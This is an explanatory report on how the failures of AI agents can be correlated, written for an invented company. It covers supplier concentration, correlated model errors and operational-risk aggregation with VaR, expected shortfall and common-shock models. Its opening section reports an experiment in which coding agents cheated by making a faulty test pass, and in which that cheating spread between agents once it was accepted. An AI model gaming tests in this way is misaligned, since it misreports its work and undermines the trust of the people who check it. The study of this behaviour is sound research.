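Agents that read one another's work can copy one another's mistakes and shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and asked agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

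Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests.

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% if the record held only honest work |
| A note in the record said an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
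| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat first, and rejected it in 171 of 172 cases | 34% | 7% of agents working alone, in a separate experiment |
| Agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| A new agent took over the next problem with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty record |

Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. But permission doesn't explain why a third of agents cheated after the reviewer's rejection. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record also shows other agents a method that works, whatever its label.

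Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating that spreads on one task may not spread on another.

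Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. In smaller teams with an unlabeled record, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second warning. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Results also varied by model, with an accepted cheat raising the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

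Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could fully pass. Similar dead ends occur in office work. Suppose an agent at the company receives an invoice without an order number and fills in an old one. The payment goes through, the shared log marks the invoice as paid, and other agents can see that the shortcut worked. Vaid's results make it plausible that they would copy it, but don't measure how often. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. At the company, that would mean independently checking each payment before the log records a success.

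### Supplier concentration and what offsets it

Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other systems run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents use. These figures are rough, since they also note that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three model suppliers. The figures matter most to insurers, because a failure at one supplier could bring claims from many customers at once, which Leung and colleagues consider the one truly new problem in insuring AI. For the invented company, the relevant figure is the share of its own systems that depend on one supplier, which is 100%.

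Backup suppliers reduce the danger, and most developers of AI applications keep one ready, according to Trout and colleagues. Overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok tested that arrangement on September 3, 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but a failure of all three at once unusual. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI an outage at its Memphis computing center, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

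Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages, but the providers may be linked in ways a customer would not see. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that SpaceXAI apologized to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, and that Anthropic rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, although OpenAI's own explanation is evidence against that. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google's service history lists no incident for its Gemini model that day. A company that used Claude with Gemini as its backup could probably have kept working, while one that paired Claude with Grok might have lost both.

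A backup model helps most with outages, because a system can switch to it automatically when requests fail. A faulty update does not trigger this switch. The backup needs its own tests, because a harmful-error rate measured on one model does not apply to another. It protects against wrong answers only if its mistakes differ from the main model's.

Each supplier also offers several model families, which tend to fail in different ways. A bad update to one may not affect the others, so a company could move its systems to another family without changing suppliers. Switching families would not have helped on November 23, when the errors affected all of Anthropic's families at once.

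Suppliers also repair faults quickly. On November 23, Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after it first reported the problem. Trout and colleagues argue that hidden faults have less time to build up when suppliers rebuild much of the technology every few months. They contrast this with toxic chemicals, whose victims may sue decades later. The argument is good for faults whose harm ends with a repair, but weaker for stolen data. Companies that installed the malicious LiteLLM versions still had to replace their passwords and keys after removing the program. Frequent rebuilding also means more updates, any of which could be faulty.

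### Mapping the company's shared components

Trout and colleagues want insurers to map which suppliers, clouds, tools and data sources AI agents share. A company can do this for its own systems with a table. In the invented example below, each number is the count of systems in the row that depend on the component in the column. The last column instead covers a common trigger. It counts systems that refuse customers' requests, which a single court ruling could affect.

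| Systems | Language model | Main cloud service | Reply template | Supplier database | Payment tool | Refuses customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoice approval (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer replies (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warranty claims (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Purchasing (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Software and IT (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
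| Staff questions (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 20 systems** | **20** | **14** | **7** | **4** | **8** | **4** |

The bottom row shows how many systems each component's failure could affect. A bad edit to the reply template would affect seven systems, which make 3.5 million decisions a year. Fewer systems use the payment tool than the cloud service, but the payment tool may be the greater danger because a fault in it could send money to the wrong people, while a cloud outage would mostly cause delays. The company still has to estimate how often each component fails and what a failure costs.

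The table also helps with decisions about suppliers. If the company moved 10 systems to a second supplier's model, a faulty update would reach 10 systems instead of 20, but a failure of the main cloud service would still reach 14. If the company connected both models through one program such as LiteLLM, the table would need a new column for that program, with a total of 20.

Components have their own dependencies, which the company can discover only by asking its suppliers. The LiteLLM attackers got in with credentials they had obtained by compromising Trivy, a security scanner, so a LiteLLM customer that had never used Trivy could still be harmed by its failure.

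The company also needs a second list, showing which systems read or change one another's work, because failures can spread through those connections. It needs both lists because Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing agents into separate groups can limit spread but does not reduce their common exposure to a shared model. For example, the purchasing systems write orders and the invoice system approves invoices that match them, so a wrong order can lead to a wrong payment that passes the check. If the four software and IT systems write code for the other 16 systems, one mistake could reach all 16, even though these four look like the safest group in the table because they share only the language model with the others.

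## How similar are the mistakes of different AI models?

The invented company could catch wrong answers by having a second supplier's model also read every invoice, and sending a clerk any invoice on which the two models disagree about payment. Each model is wrong on 1% of the 500,000 invoices, or 5,000 a year. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of those 5,000, or 50 invoices a year. If the second model fails wherever the first does, both are wrong on all 5,000, and the company has paid for a second model that catches no errors.

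### Agreement between suppliers' models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied over 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice exams. One dataset, from Stanford's public model ranking HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second ranking, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

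Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. The 60% also measures only how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates these two quantities. When the company's models only decide whether to pay, two wrong answers always match, so only the rate at which both are wrong matters. When the models read an amount from an invoice, they can give different wrong amounts, and the mismatch would still alert a clerk.

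Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

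Spiro compares these figures with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise. But part of the correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone would decide whether both were too high or too low. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

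Programs written by different AI models can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program and their versions often failed together. This time AI agents wrote the programs, using models from several suppliers and three programming languages. Across a million test cases, two or more of the 48 programs tested failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear refund policy could likewise mislead every supplier's model.

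### The effective number of models

The effective number of independent models expresses a correlation as a head count. If *n* models' errors all have the same variance and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is the variance of one model's error multiplied by [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The bracket is the same one that described correlated decisions within one system. Independent errors would give 1/*n*, so the *n* correlated models do as well as this many independent ones:

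effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to ten copies of a small Llama model that traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. As the number of copies *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so even a thousand copies would be equivalent to only 1.43 independent forecasters.

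| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the formula predicts, the market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 traders, no better than the 70% of one copy working alone. Across four model families from different developers, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also traced part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. The study's questions come from a test of popular misconceptions, which models may be especially likely to share.

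Larger models from more suppliers gave a similar result on a different task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kind of task and found they were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The number depends on the purpose, though. At reproducing the spread of human opinion, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

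The effective number does not show how often all the models fail at once. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions. In one case, either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question. In another, either one or all three are wrong. If the four possible patterns in each case are equally common, the correlation between every pair of models is zero in both cases. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and never in the first.

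In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 suppliers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew. The pairwise correlation is therefore enough for a company with one backup model, but a company that expects five models to cover for one another has to count the cases where all five fail.

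### How much a second supplier helps

The chance that two models are both wrong follows from their error rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation *r* between their errors:

both wrong = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Using different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. Error rates were high, so about half of the joint errors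 would have happened even if the errors were uncorrelated, and lowering the correlation could remove only some of the other half.

Chance accounts for a much smaller share of joint errors when errors are rare. If two models are each wrong on 1% of invoices, the first term of the formula gives 50 joint errors a year whatever the correlation. The total is about 1,830 at a correlation of 0.36 and about 1,340 at 0.26. Choosing the second model from another family would remove about a quarter of the company's joint errors, if correlations on its invoices were similar to those Gorbett and colleagues measured. They may not be, since the invoices have little in common with the cases in that study.

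Even 1,340 joint errors are far fewer than the 5,000 that one model makes. Ron and colleagues found a comparable gain when three programs voted on each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the versions, the figure was less than 30%.

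Choosing models that write differently can work better than choosing a second brand at random. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. They then picked groups of five whose writing differed most. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of equally accurate models. The gain is modest, but the method needs no graded answers, so a company could use it to shortlist models.

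### Hard questions or shared habits?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan reexamine the exam data that Kim and colleagues used and argue that much of this apparent similarity depends on what researchers count as normal agreement. Even unrelated models tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. A baseline calculated only from each model's overall accuracy counts the resulting agreement as excess.

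Suppose 2% of the company's invoices are hard, and each model gets 40% of the hard ones wrong and 0.2% of the rest, or about 1% overall. Within each group, the two models' errors are independent. Both models are still wrong on 16% of the 10,000 hard invoices, or 1,600 a year, while the accuracy baseline predicts 50. The correlation over all invoices is 0.31, only because the same invoices are hard for both models.

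Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from the models' answers, using a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement on the HELM data shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the second ranking, which has more varied models, some excess agreement remained. It correlated with who had built the models rather than with which subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues accept that some of the similarity there is real.

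The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. If every model in a group shares a blind spot, the method treats the question as hard. The small excess on HELM could therefore mean that its models are independent, or that they are too alike for the method to detect their correlation. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They advise researchers to justify the baseline in advance and to report results under several baselines.

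Kohli's study offers a partial answer because it measures difficulty without using the models, treating a question as hard if the 100 people disagreed about it. If the nine judges' votes had been independent, they should have been right about 94% of the time, but they were right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% when the questions were divided more finely by difficulty. This result does not refute Jo and colleagues either, because questions that are easy for people can still be hard for every language model.

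A company adding up its losses mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the 1,600 invoices that both models get wrong cost the same whether the models share a habit or the invoices are hard to read. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show the same thing with 15 models that estimated quantities such as large populations or tiny masses. On any one question, the errors of copies of a model varied independently around that model's typical error. Across questions, however, the correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, because some questions misled all the models. Averaging 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

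When two systems handle separate cases, shared difficulty does not change their combined expected loss. It makes the yearly total more variable, and bad years worse, only if hard cases reach both systems in the same period rather than being spread evenly over time. This might happen when a large vendor changes its paperwork and both the purchasing and invoice systems struggle with it.

The dispute matters for prevention. In the invented example, sending the 10,000 hard invoices to clerks would remove 80% of each model's errors. Adding a third supplier's model with the same weakness would still leave 640 invoices that all three get wrong. If the shared errors instead came from similar training, a model trained differently might get right some invoices that the first two get wrong.

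### Exam questions and company cases

Almost all these measurements come from exams, puzzles and public forecasting questions, and question format alone can change the result. Chen asked a set of models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so when many models guess, at least one is usually right. An invoice system has no options to guess from, so multiple-choice results probably understate how often all the company's models would fail together.

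Exams also contain far more hard questions than ordinary office work does. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of items, compared with 1% for the hypothetical invoice system, and a correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at the other. The company's systems would also share its instructions and databases, and exams would not measure the joint mistakes these cause.

Kim and colleagues' study of hiring is the closest test to office work. In it, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were surely poor candidates, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

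*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how several models can all fail on the same small group of people or cases, while scoring well overall, if that group is missing from the data they learned from. A company should look for such groups in its own records. A group that makes up one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. A test that also leaves the group out would not show the problem.

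### Measuring joint errors in-house

A company can measure joint errors directly if it gives the same cases to each model:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases, such as 3,000 invoices, and have clerks decide the right answers without seeing any model's answer.
2. Run each model on every case, with the instructions, data and answer format that it would have in real use.
3. Record which models were wrong on each case and whether their wrong answers matched.
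4. For each pair of models, multiply the two numbers of errors and divide by the number of cases. Nogueira and colleagues use this as the overlap to expect if failures are independent.
5. Compare it with the actual overlap, and count the cases that every model got wrong.

Suppose two models each make 30 errors on the 3,000 invoices. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 30 × 30 / 3,000, or 0.3 invoices. If they are both wrong on 9, the overlap is 30 times as large, the correlation is about 0.29, and the company should expect 1,500 joint errors a year. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 9 shared errors. The method Chen uses for the uncertainty of joint failures gives a 95% range of about 700 to 2,800 a year.

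Testing more hard cases narrows the range of the estimate. The company could test 1,500 hard invoices and 1,500 ordinary ones, then weight each result by how common that type is. If both models were wrong on 240 of the hard ones, it would expect 1,600 joint errors a year among its 10,000 hard invoices, give or take about 200. The ordinary ones would probably produce no joint errors, but finding none in 1,500 rules out only rates above 0.2%, or about 980 a year. Separate results also help the company decide how to prevent joint errors. If the overlap among hard invoices is no larger than chance predicts, the company should send those invoices to people rather than look for a more unusual model.

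Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some joint errors without checking the answers, which is the expensive part. The company asks each model two separate questions: whether an invoice matches its order, and whether it does not. A model that says yes to both must be wrong on one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer. In the researchers' tests on written answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of the joint errors after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It therefore gives only a minimum for the number of joint errors, but the company could run it on all 500,000 invoices.

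The company cannot give the same test to systems that do different jobs, such as refunds and software repairs, but it can compare weekly counts of the errors that its checks catch. Over 52 weeks, a correlation below about 0.27 between two systems' counts could easily be due to chance. Small counts also make real connections look weaker. The invoice system's checks catch about 94 errors a week, and chance alone moves that figure by about 10. If two such systems' underlying error rates rose and fell in perfect step by 10%, the correlation between their weekly counts would be only about 0.5.

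## How much do shared failures add to the total?

The expected losses of the company's 20 systems add up to the same total whether or not the systems fail together. But the losses in the worst years depend on whether they do, so the company has to make an assumption about joint failures before calculating a VaR or ES for the whole group. Banks had to make the same kind of assumption when they combined the cells of their grids.

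Simplifying the invented company makes the options easy to compare. Each of the 20 systems still averages 0.05 severe events a year, but every event now costs $3 million, close to the average in the earlier model. With the cost fixed, any difference in the worst years between the options comes from how the failures coincide. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $3 million, or $3 million a year.

### How banks add up their cells

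The simplest method is to add the VaRs of the cells. Basel II required banks to do this unless they could convince their supervisor that their own correlation estimates were sound, even for periods of stress (Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009, *Dynamic operational risk*). Adding VaRs amounts to assuming perfect dependence, meaning that all cells have their worst years together. Each of the company's systems has a 99% VaR of $3 million, because it has at least one severe event in 4.9% of years but two or more in only 0.12%. The 20 VaRs add up to $60 million.

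The company could instead treat the systems as independent, which Frachot and colleagues considered more realistic for a bank. The total number of severe events in a year then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. There are three or fewer events in 98.1% of years and four or fewer in 99.6%, so the 99% VaR is four events, or $12 million.

The square-root rule is a popular shortcut for independent cells. It takes the square root of the sum of the cells' squared unexpected losses, where a cell's unexpected loss is its VaR minus its expected loss. Each of the company's 20 systems has an unexpected loss of $2.85 million, so the rule gives √20 × $2.85 million, or $12.7 million. Adding back the total expected loss gives a VaR of $15.7 million, which is higher than the correct $12 million because the rule is exact only for normally distributed losses.

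At Crédit Lyonnais, the rule erred in the other direction. Frachot and colleagues calculated how much smaller the bank's total capital charge would be than the sum of the cells' charges if the cells were independent:

| Capital charge based on | Exact reduction | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected loss, 99% | 40.0% | 43.9% |
| Unexpected loss, 99.9% | 37.9% | 40.9% |
| VaR, 99% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
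| VaR, 99.9% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

If the cells' 99.9% VaRs had added up to €100 million, independence would have reduced the total to €66.8 million, while the rule would have given €64.1 million. The calculation shows how much independence would lower the bank's total, but it does not test whether the cells were independent. Shevchenko writes that a 20% reduction is not uncommon for banks that model the dependence between their cells.

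### When pooling raises the VaR

Frachot and colleagues note that the total VaR can in theory exceed the sum of the individual VaRs, so perfect dependence is not necessarily the worst case. This can happen when each system's bad years are too rare to affect its own VaR but together are common enough to affect the total, as with the two systems whose bad years never coincided. Very heavy tails can have the same effect.

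Suppose two independent systems each have yearly losses that follow the generalized Pareto distribution from the earlier comparison, with a median of $1 million and ξ equal to 1. Each has a 99% VaR of $99 million, so the VaRs add up to $198 million. Each system loses more than $198 million in about 0.5% of years, so at least one does in slightly more than 1% of years. In some other years, two large losses together exceed $198 million. The pair's 99% VaR is therefore higher than the sum, at about $203 million. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that pooling independent Pareto losses with infinite averages raises VaR at every level. *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) gives an example with the same severity distribution in which the two losses are always both above or both below their medians, but within each half one rises as the other falls. The 99% VaR of that pair is about $2 million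 above the sum of the separate VaRs.

Real losses can have tails this heavy. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates for cyberattack losses that correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7, and an analysis in which six of eight bank business lines had infinite average losses. Capping the losses makes the average finite but does not remove the problem. If neither system could lose more than $250 million, the 99% VaR of the pair would still be $203 million, because the cap changes only losses above $250 million.

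ES does not have this weakness if the average loss is finite. In the fixed-cost example, each system has a 99% ES of about $3.4 million, so the ES of all 20 cannot exceed $67 million, however their failures coincide. A company that does not know how its systems' failures are related can use that sum as a ceiling on its total ES.

### Linking the systems with a copula

Between independence and perfect dependence, banks often use a copula, a formula that links the percentiles of several distributions. The analyst keeps each system's own loss distribution and uses the copula only to decide how good and bad years coincide. With the Gaussian copula, the most common kind, each simulated year takes three steps:

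1. Draw one number per system from the normal bell curve, with a chosen correlation between the numbers.
2. Convert each number to its percentile, so that 1.64, for example, becomes the 95th.
3. Look up the loss at that percentile in the system's own distribution, then add up the losses.

The choice of copula matters most in the worst years. Peters and colleagues compare three copulas that differ in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values to occur together. The Gumbel copula has it for large losses, the Clayton copula has it only for small ones, and the Gaussian copula has it for neither. The table shows the chance that one system's loss exceeds its VaR in a year when another system's loss exceeds its own.

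| Copula | Beyond the 99% VaR | Beyond the 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent systems) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Clayton | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 13% | 5% |
| Gumbel | 42% | 41% |

The three copulas have the same overall strength of dependence. Under each one, if the company picked two years at random, there would be a two-thirds chance that the same year was worse for both systems. The rows differ mainly in years that come once in a century or less often, so ten years of records could not show which row is right. A supplier's update that breaks every system at once would most resemble the Gumbel row.

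Most banks that use copulas apply them to the yearly number of events rather than to the losses, according to Shevchenko, who adds that even perfect dependence between the numbers has little effect on capital. Brunel (2014), in *Analytical models of operational risk and new results on the correlation problem*, gives a formula that explains why. If costs are lognormal and independent of one another, the correlation between two cells' yearly losses is the correlation between their event counts multiplied by

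*e*<sup>−σ₁²/2 − σ₂²/2</sup>

With the company's sigma of 1.5, this factor is 0.105. Even if two systems always had the same number of events, their yearly losses would have a correlation of only about 10%, because most of the variation in losses would come from the random cost of each event.

Brunel, then head of risk and capital modeling at the French bank Société Générale, applied the formula to 21 cells of a database of losses at financial firms. The highest correlation the model allowed between two cells averaged 1.3% across pairs, and almost all the values were below 4%. This is little reassurance about AI, because cells such as property damage and outside fraud have few causes in common, whereas all 20 of the company's systems use one language model. Correlation can also be low when a serious joint failure is possible but rare.

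### One shock that hits all 20 systems

The common-shock model represents joint failures directly. In the version that Shevchenko describes, each system's number of severe events is the sum of two independent Poisson counts, one for its own failures and one for shocks that affect every system. If shocks happen λ<sub>C</sub> times a year and two systems have total rates λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, the correlation between their counts is

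λ<sub>C</sub> / √(λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose each of the company's systems has 0.04 severe events a year of its own, and a shock makes all 20 fail 0.01 times a year. Each system still has 0.05 severe events a year, so its record would look the same as if failures were independent. The expected loss is also unchanged, at $2.4 million a year from separate failures plus $0.6 million from the shock, which costs $60 million when it happens. The correlation between two systems' counts is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2.

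The table compares this case with several others. In every row, each system has 0.05 severe events a year and the company's expected loss is $3 million.

| Shared failures | 99% VaR | 99% ES | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $13 million | $15 million |
| All 20 systems, once in 200 years | $12 million | $38 million | $66 million |
| All 20 systems, once in 100 years | $18 million | $62 million | $66 million |
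| All 20 systems, once in 91 years | $60 million | $63 million | $66 million |
| Each system with a 50% chance, once in 50 years | $33 million | $39 million | $45 million |

With a shock once in 100 years, the 99% ES is almost five times as high as without one, but the 99% VaR rises only from $12 million to $18 million. The VaR rises so little because at least one shock happens in 0.995% of years, just under the 1% of years that a 99% VaR leaves out. Almost all of the worst 1% are shock years, so the VaR is the loss in the worst of the ordinary years that remain. If the shock came once in 91 years instead, it would happen in 1.09% of years and the VaR would jump to $60 million. The ES would barely change, because it averages the losses in the worst 1% of years, which are almost all shock years in both cases.

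No company could tell a once-in-100-years shock from a once-in-91-years shock, so it should not rely on a single value-at-risk (VaR) level. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers estimate 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses for each scenario, and the choice can matter a great deal. If the shock comes once in 200 years, the 1-in-100-year loss is $12 million and the 1-in-250-year loss is $60 million.

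The last row of the table covers partial shocks, a variant that Shevchenko also describes. A shock that hits about half of the systems and happens twice as often as the once-in-100-years shock produces a higher 99% VaR but a lower ES and 99.9% VaR. Losses in the most extreme years depend more on how many systems a shock hits than on how often it happens.

The fivefold increase in ES also depends on each failure having a fixed cost. With the lognormal costs of the earlier model, one very expensive event can cause a terrible year even when systems fail independently, and the 99% ES is roughly $70 million. The once-in-100-years shock could raise it to at most about $125 million, less than double. Shared failures add proportionately more when individual failures have similar, moderate costs.

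Costs may also rise and fall together within a shock, and Shevchenko considers it reasonable to model this. If the 20 systems' lognormal costs are independent, the shock's total cost has a standard deviation of about $40 million. If all 20 systems have the same cost, for instance because the same faulty update ran everywhere for the same number of days, the standard deviation is about $180 million. The average total is $62 million in both cases.

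### A shock for each shared component

The model allows a separate shock for each shared component. The company's dependency table listed six sources of shocks (five components and a possible court ruling), each of which would hit between four and 20 systems. Suppose each shock happens once in 400 years and costs $3 million per affected system, though real rates and costs would differ by source.

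The refund and warranty systems share four of the six sources of shocks, so the correlation between their failure counts is 4 × 0.0025 / 0.05, or 0.2. The software and staff-question systems share only the language model, so their correlation is 0.05. If each system's own failures make up the rest of its failure rate of 0.05, the expected loss is still $3 million, but the 99% VaR is $21 million, the 99% ES is about $40 million and the 99.9% VaR is $63 million. The language model accounts for almost 40% of the 99% ES.

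Analysts can calculate these figures with Panjer's recursion instead of simulation. Under the root-cause rule, each shock is one loss event, and independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count. The company's yearly loss therefore follows an ordinary frequency-and-severity model in which a few events cost $12 million to $60 million.

The shock rates are the hardest part to estimate. The company's two years of records provide 40 system-years of evidence about separate failures but only two years of evidence about shocks to the language model. Two years without a shock are compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as 1.5 a year. Insurers also have few comparable risks to draw on. Leung and colleagues point out that hurricanes and pandemics have an outside trigger and a measurable intensity, whereas a fault in a widely used model has neither an outside trigger nor an obvious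 scale of severity. The rates would therefore come mostly from expert judgment and suppliers' records of past faults.

*Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) notes that common-shock models allow only positive correlations between systems. In the Poisson counts these models use, past failures also have no effect on the chance of future ones, although fixing a recurring fault makes a repeat less likely. A model with a constant shock rate could therefore overstate the risk just after a supplier has fixed a fault, provided that the repair does not cause a new one.

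### Why more systems don't dilute a common shock

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a common shock puts a floor under the ES of a fleet, their term for a group of agents, no matter how many agents the fleet has. In the simplest version, every agent loses an amount *M* if the shock happens, which has probability *p*. Each agent also has losses of its own, which average μ and are independent of the other agents' losses and of the shock. If *p* is no larger than 1 − τ, where τ is the ES level (0.99 for the 99% ES), then as the number of agents grows, the ES of the average loss per agent approaches

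*Mp* / (1 − τ) + μ

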